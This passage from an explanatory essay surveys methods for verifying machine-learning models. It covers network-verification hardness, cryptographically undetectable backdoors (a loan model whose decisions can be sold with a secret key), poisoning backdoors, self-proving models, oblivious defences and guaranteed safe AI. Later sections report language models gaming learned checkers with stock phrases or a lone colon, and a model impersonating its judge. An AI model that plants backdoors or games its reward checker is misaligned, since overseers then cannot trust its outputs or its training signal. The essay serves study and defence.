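equals 1 when "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 when it is false. One more unit can combine m such conditions by computing ReLU(s − (m − 1)), where s is their sum. The result is 1 only if all m conditions hold.

Anyone can therefore turn a logical formula of this kind into a small network that outputs 1 exactly when its input makes the formula true. Certifying that the network never outputs 1 means proving that the formula has no solution, and nobody knows a method that gives a short proof for every such formula. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a bad input is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, for ReLU networks whose inputs can be any numbers in a range.

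This result concerns the worst case, but the same researchers verified several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small trained blocks that answer questions about families by following chains of statements. In all 23 training runs that succeeded, the block provably never answers yes when the answer is no. It also answers every question correctly, however many statements there are, under conditions such as a limit on its number of processing steps. Lean has checked nine of the proofs.

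Proofs can catch errors that testing misses. One block from an unsuccessful run was right on all 3,000 random tests when allowed to run until it settled. In normal use it stops earlier, and it then gave wrong answers on chains of four or more statements. The proof procedure rejected the block. But the proofs assume that each block receives the correct inputs from the language model it works with, and the researchers could only measure how often that happens.

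### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Although checking is hard in the worst case, auditors might still be able to check the networks people actually train. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest developer can sometimes prevent this. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company can sell approvals by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by slightly altering it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

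The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, any training method can be modified to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. Even someone who can query both the clean and the backdoored versions could not feasibly find an input on which they differ.

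In the second theorem, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. It covers a training method called random Fourier features, which produces networks with one hidden layer. A similar result covers simple ReLU networks under a different assumption.

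A backdoor is "undetectable" if every efficient test passes clean and backdoored models with almost exactly the same probability. So if an auditor has only the finished model, any efficient test that rejects every backdoored model will also reject almost every clean model produced by the same training method.

Testing the model's accuracy doesn't help, because altered applications almost never appear among ordinary ones. A proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data is not enough either, because in the second theorem the company tampers only with the random numbers that the program uses. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself or make the company prove that they were random. This could work if the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the company to choose the data and the method.

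Neither theorem shows that a developer could hide such a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who can read its weights. The first construction is not designed to hide the backdoor from such a reader. The second plants it in random weights that training does not change, but developers of language models train all the weights, and nobody has proved that the backdoor would survive this. Anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can also work out the second backdoor's key.

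Some other backdoors protect the attacker less. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attack works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the trigger detector. If the rule that determines which inputs are triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy rule and both failed with a cryptographically hard one.

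The defender in these tests needs examples of triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko therefore shows that a defender with such examples can reconstruct the kind of backdoor tested, but not that an auditor without them can detect one. The result also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, because they tamper with the random numbers or the weights directly.

### Guarantees over a known distribution

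A client who knows what inputs to expect can estimate a model's error rate by testing the model on a random sample of them. About 18,400 labelled examples are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, and the guarantee holds even if the developer is dishonest, as long as the developer cannot predict the sample.

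As with replay, showing that failures are rare takes much larger samples. It takes about three million tests without a failure to be confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even below that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail nearly a thousand times a day. The estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample, and an attacker with a backdoor key will choose different ones.

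A client may also want to know whether a better model was possible. A model that is wrong 15 per cent of the time could be close to the best of its type, or far from it. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how the developer could prove that its model is nearly the best in a given class. They point out that proving the model was trained correctly would not be enough, because the training data might be skewed, and even flawless training on good data can produce a model that performs badly.

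For one class of simple classifiers, a client with the developer's help needs only about the square root of the number of examples it would need to estimate the best achievable error by itself. For another class, the client needs almost as many examples to verify a model as to train one. Mutreja and Shafer (2026) extend the approach to some algorithms that use data only through statistical queries, such as requests for averages. None of these results covers anything as complex as a language model.

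### Models that prove each answer

A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that its answer to a particular question is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to supply a proof with each answer, and a hand-written verifier checks the proof. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every model, so the user doesn't have to trust the training.

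Their experiment used greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. The soundness error is zero, meaning that no proof of a wrong answer can pass. For example, no proof would pass if the model answered 9, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

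A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time when it didn't have to prove its answers. After training on examples of valid proofs, it proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3 per cent. Adding intermediate steps to the examples worked best, and the model then answered correctly 98.6 per cent of the time and gave a valid proof 96.0 per cent of the time. In the remaining 4 per cent of cases, the user gets no verified answer, but the verifier never accepts a wrong one.

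The method works only if someone can write a sound verifier for the task. That is possible for many questions in mathematics, but nobody has a formal definition of a safe reply to a medical question, so a verifier has nothing to check such a reply against.

### Removing a fault without finding it

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

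Suppose the right answer to x is always 7x modulo 101, but a model has a backdoor at x = 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. The user knows that the right answer is a fixed multiple of x modulo 101, but doesn't know which multiple or that the backdoor exists. To find the answer for 20, the user picks a random number r, say 50, and asks the model about 20 + r and r, which are 70 and 50. The model returns 86 and 47, and the difference is 39. Each question on its own is a random number, so the backdoor spoils the result for only about 2 per cent of the choices of r. The user can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

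Goldwasser and colleagues prove that methods like this work when the right answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no questions, including those that a shallow decision tree can answer. The methods assume nothing about how the developer built the model, but they require it to have a certain average accuracy, which the user can measure. They also require a way to turn one question into several random ones whose answers determine the original answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026) write in *Backdoors in ML* that it remains an open question whether anything similar is possible for natural language.

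Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input several times and takes the most common output, needs less structure. It fails if the attacker alters the input by more than the defender expected, or has corrupted the model's answers for all the nearby inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. A defender can sometimes do this even if nobody can tell from the model alone that it has a backdoor, but the defence doesn't work for every type of model.

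### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious reply to the sceptics is a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, provided those surroundings behave as the world model predicts.

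Supporters want developers to supply a proof that a system is safe, and overseers to refuse any system without one. Rice's theorem and the hardness of network verification are less of an obstacle to this approach, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary network is safe. Checking a finished proof is easy, and developers can change a design until they can prove it safe. Even a backdoored model might be usable if a small, verified program checked each action the model proposed and blocked any that lacked a valid proof.

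Both sides cite chip design. Engineers have proved that a circuit for dividing 64-bit floating-point numbers is correct, using seven and a half hours of computation. They only have to do this once, and proofs about larger parts of the chip can rely on the result. Supporters expect AI to make such work much faster. Critics reply that chip makers still test complete designs by simulation, because proofs about whole chips become unmanageable. A division circuit also has an exact specification, while nobody can write down precisely how an email will affect its readers or how a new drug will affect every patient.

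A more limited version of the idea avoids modelling the world in such detail. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach a succinct proof to an action, such as paying an invoice, to show that the action complies with a formal policy. The policy might require the amount to be below a limit and the supplier to be on an approved list. A fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier would pass if the amount were below the limit, and Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate does not show that the policy is the right one.

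The case for guaranteed safe AI is strongest for systems with a small range of actions whose effects engineers already understand. A general assistant would need a world model that includes people, and nobody has shown how to build one accurate enough for the proofs to be useful.

### Learned checkers as rewards

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Amit and colleagues proposed a training method in which the reward depends on a verifier's verdict, and they describe the widely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of it. For tasks without a hand-written verifier, developers often train a second model to judge the answers.

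A learned checker usually comes with an average accuracy, such as 99 per cent on a test set. Soundness is much stronger, because it holds whatever the prover does. The difference matters in training because training changes the answers the checker sees.

Suppose a model adds a certain phrase to 1 per cent of its answers, and the phrase makes the checker accept them even though they are wrong. The checker judges all other answers correctly, so it is 99 per cent accurate. Those other answers are honest attempts, and half of them are right. If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to how often it earns the reward, the odds of using the phrase start at 1 to 99 and double every round. After ten rounds the model uses the phrase in about 91 per cent of its answers, and after fourteen in more than 99 per cent. The checker is then wrong about almost every answer, although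 it would still score 99 per cent on the model's original answers.

Real training runs have gone wrong in this way. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that language models acting as checkers often accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or of an opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed the problem after a model in training learned to produce such openings instead of solutions. The Google DeepMind model described earlier, which learned to impersonate its judge, is another example.

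A checker's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested language models as checkers of simple logical proofs. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 92 per cent of the proofs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 81 per cent of its own. Gemini scored about 90 per cent on both. The scores are little guide to how either model would perform as a source of rewards, because none of the proofs came from a model trained to fool the checker.

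Proving that the checker ran correctly doesn't help with this problem. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a reward came from a particular model and belongs to a particular request. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing the evidence took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took an auditor about 5 seconds or less. This prevents a provider from substituting a cheaper reward model, but Liao and colleagues state that it doesn't show the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If a colon fools the model into giving an undeserved reward, the system will still produce a valid proof of that reward.

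### Prover–verifier games

Training a learned checker against provers that try to fool it can make it more robust. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as a prover–verifier game. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models solving school mathematics problems. They trained one prover to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that the verifier would also accept. They then retrained the verifier on the results and repeated the process.

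Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time found the honest prover's solutions easier to check. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. The method also needs known answers, because without them the researchers couldn't tell the verifier which solutions were wrong.

In prover–verifier games, the verifier is robust only against the provers it was trained against, or similar ones. A stronger prover may find a trick that the training provers missed. Debate has a similar limit when the judge is a learned model. Amit and colleagues point out that their own method differs from prover–verifier games because a person writes the verifier, so its soundness can be proved.

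### Evidence that would change minds

The sceptics' case on backdoors would be much stronger if someone extended the second 2022 theorem to language models trained in the ordinary way, with a backdoor that survived further training. The defenders would need a removal method proven to work on some useful language task. Until then, researchers could run contests in which attackers plant backdoors by any means they like and auditors with full access try to tell the altered models from clean ones. Success would be evidence only about the kinds of attack in the contest, but if the auditors did no better than chance, companies would have good reason not to rely on audits of finished models.

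Settling the dispute over guaranteed safe AI requires testing a system in real use, such as a controller for part of an electricity grid. Its developers would publish the world model, the specification and the proof in advance, and outsiders would then record every harmful incident. Harm caused while the system met its specification would show that the specification was inadequate. If the system broke its specification despite a valid proof, the world model must have been wrong. A low rate of both kinds of failure over several years would answer the critics for that type of system, and supporters could then test a system that deals more with people.

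Developers should report how well a learned checker works after a model has trained against it. Researchers can choose problems whose answers they know, hide the answers from both the prover and the checker, and train the prover until its reward stops rising. They can then measure what share of the accepted answers are wrong, and repeat the experiment with stronger provers. If that share stayed low as the provers improved, defenders could reasonably trust such checkers on similar problems, even without a soundness theorem. If it rose, a checker's accuracy before training would be a poor guide to whether it was safe to use as a reward.
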